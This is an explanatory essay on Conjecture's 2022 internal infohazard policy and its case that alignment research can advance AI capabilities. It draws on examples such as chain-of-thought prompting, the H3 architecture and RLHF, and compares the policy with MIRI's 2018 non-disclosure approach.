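# Conjecture's 2022 infohazard policy and its reasoning about research that advances AI capabilities

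## What did Conjecture's infohazard policy require?

Conjecture, a small London company, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on 29 July 2022. The policy set rules for keeping some of the company's own artificial intelligence research secret. Conjecture worked on alignment, which is research into making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Researchers usually contrast this with work on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do and how cheaply developers can train them to do it. The two are hard to separate. Interpretability research, for instance, studies what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs, and someone who discovers why a network learns well may also discover how to make it learn faster. Conjecture was certain that some of its staff would make such discoveries, and it wrote the policy to stop them from spreading.

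In its launch announcement of 8 April, Conjecture (2022) said it would follow non-disclosure by default, a rule that results stay internal unless someone decides to release them. The announcement described the company's founders and early staff as mostly alumni of EleutherAI, a loose online group that, by contrast, built language models and released them openly. Conjecture had formed in March 2022 with five early employees and three founders, Sid Black, Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy, who became chief executive, according to *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022).

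"Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined broadly as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Conjecture noted that people had since used "infohazard" to mean either information that harms whoever hears it or information that makes collective destruction more likely as it spreads. Conjecture used the word for a special case of the second meaning, information that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

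Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had objected to that usage two weeks earlier in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022). He wanted to keep the word for things a person would ask not to hear, such as the ending of a half-read novel. Reading the DNA sequence of smallpox harms nobody's mind, but society is safer if nobody has it. Yudkowsky worried that the word's mystical overtones from the first kind of case would carry over to the second, which is a matter of ordinary secrecy. He settled on "exfohazard" for the second kind. Conjecture, which thanked Yudkowsky among others for feedback on its draft, kept "infohazard" and said which sense it meant.

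Others had called for a policy of this kind before Conjecture published one. LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment field publishes, lists Vanessa Kosoy's September 2020 post *Needed: AI infohazard policy* on its *Information Hazards* index page. But Conjecture saw little that an organisation could actually follow. The company gave three reasons for publishing its own rules. It wanted outsiders to be able to hold it to account ("shame on us if we break this principle"). It hoped that organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely, since each would know what the other might pass on and to whom. It also expected readers to improve on the draft.

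### What counted as a hazard

Conjecture drew the scope narrowly. The rules covered direct hazards about AGI capabilities, and left out anything that would merely embarrass the company. They bound employees, interns and collaborators, and did not reach back to earlier conversations. Conjecture listed five things that staff should presume to be hazardous:

1. leaking code that trains networks faster;
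2. leaking a new technique that trains them faster;
3. leaking a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques;
4. letting outsiders know that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a technique for faster training that is already in the literature;
5. letting outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in doing so.

All five examples concern the speed of training. The policy presumably also covered techniques that make a trained model reason better, but it gave staff no example of one.

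Conjecture included the last two items, even though anybody can read about the technique in question, because its interest would draw attention to the idea. Bostrom had already named this an "attention hazard" and explained that someone looking for a powerful method has to search through everything in print, so any hint about which items are worth trying shortens the search. A competent team's choice of one training method out of hundreds is such a hint. Conjecture's staff therefore had to guard their reading habits and plans as well as their discoveries.

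### Levels, boxes and lists

Conjecture required every internal project to be labelled secret, private or public. Staff could share a secret project only with named individuals and a private project only with stated groups, such as Conjecture and Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. They could share a public project with anyone. Conjecture told staff to use "private" sparingly because it is less clear who belongs to a group than who is on a list of names. It also warned that making something public, including through a forum post or a remark in an open chat channel, could not be undone.

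The labels could apply to repositories (stores of code and files), projects or single ideas. Conjecture preferred to label whole repositories or projects, because ideas are hard to keep track of and a person can remember one secret more reliably than a hundred. It therefore chose to keep a whole project secret even where only part of it was sensitive. Conjecture acknowledged that this would restrict more information than necessary, and that secrecy hinders research, where most ideas are useful only for prompting other people's thinking.

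Each secret or private project needed an access document listing who knew about it and what they could share more widely. Everything related to a secret project was secret unless the document "whitelisted" it. Everyone who knew the secret had to agree in writing to whitelist each item, which then became private rather than public. The document was a small security risk because it recorded that a secret existed and who knew it. Conjecture accepted that risk because, without the document, people could not tell whom they were allowed to talk to.

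One person, the infohazard coordinator, had access to every secret and private project. At Conjecture this was Leahy, with Alfour, Black and the researcher Adam Shimi next in line. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a less detailed copy of the rules on Conjecture's site, gives the order by office in one place (chief executive, "CSO", which could mean chief strategy or chief science officer, chief technology officer, then research leads) and by first name in another. The coordinator settled doubtful cases. The role was also meant to give whoever ran the company a strategic overview of what it was working on and what it was deliberately leaving alone. On joint projects, each organisation's coordinator had access.

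To add a person to a secret, a member raised the name with the project lead, then told all current members and gave them a chance to object. The coordinator decided if anyone objected and could veto the addition even if nobody did, though Conjecture meant the veto only for cases where he knew something the team did not. Private information was easier to share. A member checked whether someone in the same group already had it, explained the risks to the newcomer and told colleagues afterwards. Conjecture preferred people to share both secret and private information in speech rather than in writing.

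### Getting in and getting out

When a project began, the coordinator and the project lead discussed what information it covered, where that information was already written down, who knew it and who ought to know it, and which label fitted. Any new technical or conceptual project that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" had to start as secret. Anyone could also ask for secrecy, and the burden of proof was on Leahy if he wanted to refuse.

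| Change | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Agreement of all project members and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Agreement of all project members, and approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public to private | Staff should avoid this; anything dangerous enough to withdraw should probably become secret |
| Public or private to secret | A case from whoever proposes it, which the coordinator and usually the project lead must accept |

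The rules strongly favored secrecy. A single employee could get a new project made secret more or less by asking, and any one member could keep it secret. A result could not go directly from secret to public, so on a plain reading it had to pass the internal test and then the outside one. This fits a belief that leaks, unlike delays, are irreversible. In the last row, however, the person who wanted more secrecy had to make the case, because Conjecture feared the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something already in view draws more attention to it.

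Conjecture wrote that it was still approaching people to serve as the trusted outsiders, and named the alignment researchers Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of those it was considering. The copy of the policy on its site omits the names. Consulting outsiders also increases the number of people who know the information, because reviewers have to learn it to judge it.

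Staff signed non-disclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who broke it on purpose, including senior leaders, faced immediate dismissal. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, through a process visible to everyone who shared the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide, possibly with outside reviewers. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, especially in the first months, and asked people to report them quickly so that it could fix the rules. Every quarter, the whole company was to meet to discuss the policy, and project leads were to update their access documents.

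### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture's case for secrecy between colleagues rests on a short calculation. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* people all keep them is *pⁿ*. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people, and the figures for a group of five follow from the same formula.

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | All 5 keep them | All 30 keep them |
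|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, a secret shared with five people has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of being kept, and one shared with all 30 people in the company has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with everyone in the company "will leak out". That conclusion is fair if each person's chance is 95% or 90%, but at 99% the whole company would still have about a 74% chance of keeping the secret. The conclusion therefore depends on how discreet the staff are, and Conjecture's percentages were illustrative rather than measured.

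Silos (small closed groups) limit what any one leaker can give away, but they don't make a first leak less likely. If six secrets each had a separate group of five, each secret would have a 77% chance of staying safe, and on average between four and five of the six would. The chance that all six stayed safe would still be 0.95³⁰, the same 21%. Conjecture's groups could not be fully separate, though, because the coordinator belonged to all of them.

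The formula's weakest assumption is that each person keeps or leaks a secret independently. People in one company share habits, friends and document systems. If this makes them careful or careless together, the chance that all 30 keep a secret is higher than 21%, and could in principle reach 95%, so the formula overstates the danger of wide sharing. But each person's 95% chance of keeping the secret might fall if people see that everyone around them already knows and stop being careful. Conjecture also gave no time period for its percentages, though it noted elsewhere in the policy that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

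### One project, followed through

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* includes scenarios for staff to consider as non-binding guidance. A hypothetical case shows how they fit with the rules. Two researchers are running a public interpretability project on how a language model stores dates. One of them notices that a large part of the network barely changes in the second half of training. She suspects that freezing it would cut the cost of training by a fifth, and wants to test this.

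The guidance was for her to speak privately with the project lead or with Leahy first, rather than mention the idea in the project's open channel, and to assume it is risky if nobody knows whether it is. They spin off a secret project to find out how hazardous the idea is. Its access document names the two researchers, the lead and Leahy, and her notes move to a folder that only those four can open. They agree in writing on one sentence that can be shared with others, that the team is looking at redundancy in networks. The project on dates stays public.

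If freezing saves nothing, the offshoot can become public once the team has the agreements listed in the table above, but if it does save a fifth, the offshoot stays secret. If the published work on dates points too clearly to the discovery, the lead and Leahy can make the parent project secret too, though anything the team has already posted will remain public.

In a second scenario, an idea initially seems to have a very small but nonzero chance of advancing capabilities. Conjecture allowed the researcher to discuss such an idea without treating it as secret, provided it also helped alignment. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that anything that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. An idea that cuts the cost of training by a fifth is easy to classify, but for most interpretability results a researcher would have to guess which of the two instructions applied. The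 only guidance for choosing between them was to ask when in doubt.

Suppose she is at an informal gathering of alignment researchers, and a stranger describes a similar idea. She may listen and find out how far the stranger has got, but she may not share her own results, even if the two will never meet again. Adding someone to the people allowed to know takes time, and Conjecture regarded that delay as an intended part of the system. If she blurts something out, she should talk to the lead and the coordinator before she talks to the stranger again.

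### Honesty about having secrets

Conjecture asked its staff to practise "meta-honesty". They did not have to volunteer that they were keeping a secret, but if someone asked directly, they should say that they were following a policy that hides things, and explain why. The advice on best practice is in tension with this. Conjecture wrote that a flat refusal is sometimes best, but that staff would usually find it simpler and less risky to give no hint that any infohazards exist, and suggested talking about other work.

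The two instructions are compatible as long as nobody asks a direct question, but the line between them is hard to find in conversation. In one of the company's scenarios, a researcher from another organisation asks what Conjecture's staff are working on. The company suggests describing the public projects and says the employee "may" add that private and secret ones exist. A listener who is told only about the public projects could easily think the list is complete. Formally, the duty of candour takes precedence over this advice because only the duty is part of the policy itself.

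The fourth and fifth examples of hazards make it even harder to be candid. Suppose a visitor asks whether Conjecture uses some published training method. If employees say "no" when it doesn't and "I can't discuss that" when it does, both replies reveal the answer. To keep the secret, staff would have to decline all such questions, including the harmless ones. Bostrom had warned that clumsy concealment backfires because an adversary who notices it infers that the hidden idea is valuable.

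### Accidents rather than spies

Conjecture said the policy aimed to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left protection against spying to later policies. For security reasons, Conjecture cut the section on information storage from the published version. The policy advised staff to remember that Google Docs keeps deleted passages in a file's history and to be especially careful around capabilities engineers and public figures. It also advised them not to brag to romantic partners, because every colleague would then have to trust that partner too.

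Conjecture also treated loneliness as a risk to secrecy. Most of its employees were young immigrants who socialized largely with colleagues, and colleagues talk about work. Stressed or isolated people are more likely to reveal a secret by accident, so the company considered giving everyone at least one project that wasn't secret, and adding to some groups a trusted friend who would know the outline of the work but none of the details. It didn't guarantee either measure. It also held that the strain of secrecy was appropriate to the stakes, and that by default it should avoid employing people who had difficulty keeping secrets.

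## Why did Conjecture expect safety research to make AI more capable?

In 2022, Connor Leahy explained his reasoning most fully in a comment under Conjecture's launch announcement and an interview published on LessWrong. Both were about prosaic alignment, which is alignment research on the kinds of neural network already in use, without waiting for new theory. In the comment, he called it "almost guaranteed" that anyone doing this work seriously would stumble on ideas for making AI more capable. Together, Leahy's statements and the policy contain three reasons for believing this, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

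One reason is that someone who alters a network to make it more interpretable or better aligned may accidentally find a simple change that makes it far more efficient. As an illustration, Leahy imagined a sudden fivefold gain, which would let a developer train the same model for about a fifth of the cost. He thought that events of this kind "can and will happen".

Another reason is that alignment makes models more useful. A language model that ignores what people ask of it is of limited use, however much it knows. Leahy suggested that poor alignment was one of the main things holding current models back, so even modest progress on alignment could remove a bottleneck. In the interview he went further and said that a lot of prosaic alignment work "necessarily" enhances capabilities, because a model that is better at doing what its users want is almost always a stronger model.

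The remaining reason is that safety research can draw attention to a technique. The policy addresses this with rules against revealing interest in a published technique. Leahy made a related point about GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI announced in 2020. He thought OpenAI had done 99% of the damage by publishing the paper, and compared this to the atomic bomb, whose only secret was that it was possible.

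### The seatbelt

Leahy compared non-disclosure by default to wearing a seatbelt, which drivers do on every journey even though they expect to arrive safely. Conjecture would hold back each result until it knew that sharing it was safe, because it could not undo a release. Leahy wrote that a good policy should make people share information deliberately, rather than make sharing as hard as possible.

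Although Conjecture's policy was "non-disclosure by default", Leahy expected the company to release a lot of its work, and perhaps nearly all of its interpretability research. It published some of this research in 2022. Its "polytope lens" described a network by dividing its possible internal states into regions within which the network behaves like a simple linear function. Conjecture also used sparse coding to try to split a network's tangled internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at any time.

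Leahy also wanted requests for secrecy to require "zero social capital". He had heard that safety teams at DeepMind wanted to withhold the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed that training smaller models on more data produced better models for the same computing budget. By this second-hand account, capabilities researchers objected and DeepMind published. Leahy wanted researchers at Conjecture to be able to raise such worries without risking their jobs or promotions. For the same reason, Conjecture told staff that access to a secret was not a mark of status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. The Chinchilla paper was capabilities research from the start, so the story is not evidence that safety work leads to capabilities.

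### Do the rules fit the reasoning?

The policy requires any project that could conceivably advance capabilities to start as secret. If a lot of prosaic alignment work necessarily makes models more capable, then the rule covers a lot of that work. But the policy's five examples of hazards cover only accidental discoveries and attention. None of them resembles teaching a model to follow instructions better, even though Leahy's argument about usefulness predicts that kind of gain.

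The guidance relieves part of this tension by letting staff openly discuss alignment ideas that have only a very small chance of advancing capabilities. Most interpretability results would probably meet that standard, which fits Leahy's expectation of publishing most of them. But the guidance helps little with work that makes models more useful, because that work is almost certain to advance capabilities and only the size of the gain is uncertain. Staff would need to compare how much a result helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities. Leahy seems to have had such a comparison in mind when he said that Conjecture would release something everyone agreed was a great alignment tool, but the policy doesn't explain how to make the comparison.

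### What did secrecy gain in the case of chain of thought?

Leahy's main example of successful secrecy came from EleutherAI. He said the group had made at least two capability advances before anyone else and had kept them quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model is made to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This makes models much better at multi-step problems, such as arithmetic. EleutherAI later published the idea. The paper that made it famous, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, appeared in January 2022.

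EleutherAI was probably not the only group that knew about chain of thought. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, wrote that the idea appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. The Google paper came out about a year and a half after GPT-3's release in mid-2020. EleutherAI's silence can explain only part of that delay, because other people had the idea and were free to spread it.

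In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), Conjecture said that the idea of having language models reason in steps had stayed for a few years within a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on such models. It argued that this delay had "drastically slowed down progress", since developers began training models to reason in steps once the technique was widely known. Christiano thought the idea spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. If he is right, an earlier announcement would have changed little. At most, EleutherAI's secrecy delayed others in taking the idea seriously, because its endorsement would have persuaded them sooner. That delay might have been some months, but nobody has measured it.

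The episode shows that a very simple idea can greatly improve a model, and that people can know about it for a long time before the large developers make much use of it. It is weaker evidence that safety research produces such ideas, because Leahy did not say that EleutherAI was doing safety research when it found this one. Chain of thought improves how a trained model reasons rather than how fast it trains, so Leahy's best example falls outside the five hazards on the policy's list.

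The delay may also have harmed safety. Christiano considered systems that work through steps people can read an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because people can check what the system is doing and intervene. On that view, anyone who kept chain of thought quiet was also holding back a safety technique.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The best-documented case of interpretability research contributing to AI capabilities began when researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, studied "induction heads", components of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Leahy" has followed "Connor" once in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Leahy" the next time "Connor" appears. The researchers argued that these components account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

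*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used that finding to improve state space models, a rival to the transformer, which is the standard design for language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare every word with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary of the text, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the length. But state space models were worse at language, and the researchers wanted to know why.

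The researchers based two small tests on the induction-head research. In one, a model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker, and in the other, which value belonged to a given key. Small transformers scored 100% on both. On the marker test, where guessing would score 5%, two existing state space designs scored 36% and 7%. The researchers concluded that these models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare items far apart in a text.

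They then built a layer, H3, to supply both abilities. One part keeps a short record of recent symbols, which lets the layer detect that the previous symbol was the key. The layer then passes the current symbol, the value, to a second part that can store it for the rest of the text. When the key appears again, the layer outputs the value. H3 scored 100% on the marker test and 99.8% on the other test.

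The researchers also trained models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on ordinary web text. They measured each model's perplexity, which is how uncertain it is about what comes next, so lower is better. A transformer scored 20.6. The table compares H3 with Gated State Spaces, which had the lower perplexity of the two older designs.

| Design | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
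|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, a real capability gain that the researchers achieved through interpretability. But only the hybrids, which included two layers of ordinary attention, beat the transformer. Those layers account for nearly all of the hybrids' advantage, and H3's design, inspired by induction heads, adds only 0.2 points over the older design. A larger, 1.3-billion-parameter H3 hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer, but that speed comes from the way state space models process text, which predates the induction-head work.

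Magdalena Wache (2023), in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, thought H3 would probably not shorten timelines much and was unlikely to become the leading design. Wache still came to take the risk more seriously, because H3 was a real example of something that had been mostly a theoretical argument. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that other researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had reached state-of-the-art models. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* (2024) also saw no major capability gain that depended on interpretability.

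Those verdicts may understate H3's influence. Tri Dao, one of its lead authors, later co-designed Mamba (2023), which builds on the H3 layer, and companies including AI21 and Nvidia have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is hard to say how much the study of induction heads contributed to these models, because H3's design added little once attention was present.

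### Models that do what users want

The evidence for Leahy's point about usefulness is stronger. In early 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those rankings, then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Alignment researchers, including Christiano, had helped develop the method. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, which is a large improvement for a paying customer, even though it contained no more knowledge than GPT-3.

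Christiano did not think this made RLHF research a mistake. In a passage that Conjecture quoted and disputed, he argued that simpler methods worked nearly as well, that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers contribute only a small part of total progress. Conjecture answered that obvious ideas often go unused. It also argued that early progress is roughly exponential, so small steps taken slightly early have large effects later.

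The second half of that answer assumes that being ahead brings in money and people that would not otherwise have come. Suppose alignment researchers publish a technique worth half a year of progress one year before anyone else would have found it. AI is then half a year ahead of schedule for that year, but without the extra money and people, the lead disappears when others would have found the technique anyway. The assumption is plausible for RLHF, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT by much the same method, and Conjecture observed that researchers at the cutting edge had felt little market pressure before ChatGPT came out.

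More recent interpretability research has also made models more useful. Goodfire, a company founded to do interpretability research, uses what it learns about a model's internals to guide what the model learns in training, an approach it calls "intentional design". Two of its leaders described the first demonstration in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. It reduced hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Goodfire trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect hallucinations, and then rewarded the model for avoiding them. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so that learning to stop hallucinating would be easier than learning to fool the probe. Goodfire also found that deleting the parameters a model used for memorizing facts improved its performance on some reasoning tasks.

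The deletion result is close to what Leahy predicted, because someone studied a network and found a simple intervention that made it better at something. But the gain was far from fivefold, and Goodfire's leaders agreed that their training methods were immature and probably unsuitable for the most advanced models. The hallucination result improves both safety and the product, and investors have valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

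### Publish or withhold

Safety research may be worth publishing even if it advances capabilities. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan gave the basic case for publishing, which is that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's results, and that publication also helps newcomers find work and exposes mistakes. They knew of no case in which an attempt to make a network more interpretable had directly made it more capable, though H3 and one other paper had drawn on the induction-head research.

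They did not find this record very reassuring. They thought better tools for understanding networks would help alignment and capabilities roughly in proportion, so the lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools were still poor. They also expected a few findings to matter far more than all the rest, in which case five harmless publications would be weak evidence that the sixth would be harmless. They recommended showing results that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. This is less strict than Conjecture's rule because it restricts only results that look dangerous.

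Readers disagreed about what follows from the small size of the safety field. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing must help interpretability researchers more than capabilities researchers, because there are far fewer of them. A commenter on Wache's case study argued that if capabilities researchers are more numerous and have the easier problem, they will find most of the uses for any new insight. Which commenter is right probably depends on the particular research result. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who generally opposed secrecy, suggested asking whether a finding would directly help a capabilities researcher without teaching anyone much about how models work.

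Christiano argued for openness on different grounds. He guessed that speeding up progress by a day now, through better use of existing models, would slow it by about half a day later, because people would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much later, when researchers will be studying more dangerous systems and governments will be paying more attention, so the two effects would cancel out. He put the benefits of sharing information about what models can do at five to ten times the harms, and called this a "wild guess". He was mainly defending the publication of test results, which Conjecture's list of hazards does not mention. But Conjecture denied that there was a clear line between revealing what a model can already do and discovering a new capability, citing chain of thought as an example.

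Nate Soares of MIRI took a position between the two in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He thought interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities, and that keeping the research private would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would first produce serious capability gains, and that researchers would need to make their work private before then. He favored a network of organizations that would share results freely among themselves and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Conjecture's rules would have suited such a network, but Soares would have applied them later.

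A commenter on Soares's post objected that this treats interpretability as a search for one big insight, when much of it is toolmaking. Software tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things, which can't happen in a closed group. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant every developer could easily look inside their models.

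Others doubted that dangerous safety research was worth doing. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, told Hobbhahn and Chan that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it, and Nanda said much the same. Avoiding such work would spare an organization most of the work of keeping secrets. But researchers would have to recognize the danger beforehand, which Nanda admitted can be hard, and they could not foresee the accidental discoveries that most worried Leahy.

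## How does it compare with MIRI's policy?

MIRI adopted non-disclosure by default almost four years before Conjecture did, and for different reasons. Yudkowsky and two others founded the non-profit in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

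In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit (Soares 2018, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*). Most of MIRI's research aimed at what he called deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old who hears that eight plus infinity is still infinity may ask what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about this, but later mathematicians worked out concepts that any student can now learn.

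MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimization". In 2017 it had also begun looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by adjusting their parameters a little at a time. It wanted a method that would produce AI systems people could understand and steer, and it kept the technical details private.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

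Soares thought outsiders would lose little by not seeing MIRI's results. He compared them to the journals of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Most scientists could reasonably skip the journals and wait for Maxwell's equations. MIRI had recently published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and machine learning researchers had no practical use for it. Explaining such work also took time that MIRI's staff, who believed they were in a hurry, could spend on new research.

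Soares also expected secrecy to help people think. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about alignment might help someone build more capable AI five or ten years later. Many of them shied away from ideas they had not yet checked for this risk, and checking took effort. MIRI tried holding retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside the room without a tedious procedure and everyone's active support. Researchers, including Soares, reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. These reports come from people who favoured the arrangement, and Soares did not compare what the closed and open sessions produced.

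His remaining reason was that nobody could foresee what an insight would unlock. He explained it with two analogies.

A computer normally stores a single rounded number and doesn't track the rounding error, but in interval arithmetic it stores a lower and an upper bound. If the input to a square root is between 3.9 and 4.1, the program returns 1.974 and 2.025, and the true answer must lie between them. This guarantees a limit on the error, but it doesn't speed up programs or help anyone multiply matrices faster. If a theory of alignment turned out to be like interval arithmetic, Soares wanted MIRI to spread it as widely as possible so that developers would adopt it.

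Probability theory is the worrying case because it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to think about their algorithms. Yet the theory alone is not enough to build a program that recognizes cats in photographs, and an engineer can build one while hardly thinking about probability. A reviewer checking the early theory for hazards would have found nothing in it about image recognition. Soares thought that a successful theory of alignment might open up new directions in capabilities in the same way, and that MIRI should therefore release its insights slowly, perhaps after very long delays.

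The analogies show that both outcomes are possible, but not how likely either is. Probability theory is also a very slow hazard, since mathematicians had it for about three centuries before anyone trained a neural network to recognise images.

Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. With less work to show, MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers and try out collaborations. Visitors and outside academics would give less feedback, donors would have less to judge MIRI by, and other alignment researchers would miss useful insights. Keeping secrets would also take effort and cause social difficulties. He hoped to make up for some of the lost recruitment and was not very worried about slowing outsiders down, but he expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. He also said outsiders might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. In the discussion that followed,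 a researcher planning a dissertation on related problems said it would be frustrating to end up repeating MIRI's work.

### Point by point

| | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Most research results | Direct hazards about AGI capabilities |
| Default | Internal | Secret, if a project could conceivably advance capabilities |
| Who decides on release | Not stated | All project members and trusted outsiders |
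| Test for release | Usually a specific safety benefit | Their agreement, with no written criterion |
| Outsiders' say | None stated | Approval by a strong majority |
| Secrecy among staff | None stated | Only named people may know a secret |
| Penalty | None stated | Dismissal for deliberate leaks |
| Published procedure | Almost none | Nearly all, except information storage |

According to what the two organisations published, MIRI required a reason to publish, while Conjecture specified who had to consent to a release but not what should persuade them. MIRI may have had internal rules that Soares left out, because he was writing a strategy essay and a recruitment notice.

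The two policies differ most in how they treat talk between colleagues. Soares wanted MIRI's researchers to share ideas internally first, and to worry about the dangers only before releasing them widely. Conjecture's researchers had to worry before telling a colleague. If Soares was right that this kind of worry stops people from having ideas, Conjecture's rules would recreate that problem for anyone on a public project. Members of a secret project could talk to each other as freely as people at MIRI's retreats. Conjecture's restrictions did limit how much any one person could leak, which nothing in Soares's announcement would do.

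Soares expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research significantly. Conjecture, by contrast, thought secrecy could hurt productivity but accepted that for the sake of safety.

### What each argument assumes about timelines

Soares acknowledged that a new probability theory can be dangerous only if people have time to build on it. If deep learning was already on the brink of AGI in 2018, MIRI's theory was unlikely to influence capabilities research before AGI arrived. Most of its effect would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems, and publishing it would be less risky. But people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and Soares did not want to commit to a course that was safe only if AGI was close.

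Conjecture assumed that AGI timelines were short, telling staff that AGI was "not many years off". It also studied the kinds of networks developers were already training. Developers can almost immediately use a trick that makes such networks cheaper to train. The H3 architecture appeared within about a year of the first induction-head research.

MIRI's argument from danger therefore works only if timelines are long enough for theory to produce results. Conjecture's argument holds whether timelines are long or short, because a fivefold saving in training costs would speed up AI whenever someone found it. It is stronger if timelines are short, because other people then have less time to find the same trick themselves and so cancel out the effect of a leak.

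Shorter delays also make secrets easier to keep. Suppose each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for one year. Five people then have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of keeping it for two years, but only a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance for ten. By this reckoning, MIRI had the harder task because it wanted the option of very long delays. But half-formed theory is harder for a leaker to pass on than a training trick.

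Soares's other reasons, saving time on exposition and letting researchers think freely, matter more if there is less time left. Someone who expects AGI within a few years could accept MIRI's policy because it might speed up the work, even if they give little weight to its argument about danger. Conjecture's policy has to be justified by the danger, because the company expected it to slow the work down.

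### Kosoy's call for shared rules

Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist associated with MIRI who later gave feedback on Conjecture's draft, published a post in 2020, between the two policies. She wanted alignment researchers to agree on which results to publish, whom to ask for advice, and what to do with a result that looked dangerous. She wrote that organisations might already have their own rules but did not coordinate them, and that rules that are reasonable in isolation can work badly together.

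Kosoy linked secrecy to whether one group could build safe AGI by itself. She expected researchers to publish most results as long as building it took a collective effort, and the incentives for secrecy to grow once a single group might succeed alone. On this view, Conjecture's belief that AGI was near would not have been enough to make secrecy the general rule, because a company a few months old was unlikely to build safe AGI alone. Kosoy still allowed for withholding particular dangerous results.

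One suggestion in the discussion was to grade each result by how much it helped supply something AI still lacked, how practical it was, and how surprising it was. An abstract idea that slightly improved a known approach would score low, and a working method from outside the field that might supply something missing would score high. But a list of what AI lacked might itself be too dangerous to publish. Conjecture's policy later gave detailed answers to Kosoy's questions about whom to ask and how to handle a dangerous result, but it offered little more than its five examples on her question about criteria.

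### How MIRI's policy fared

*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) reported that MIRI was the first organisation of its kind to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

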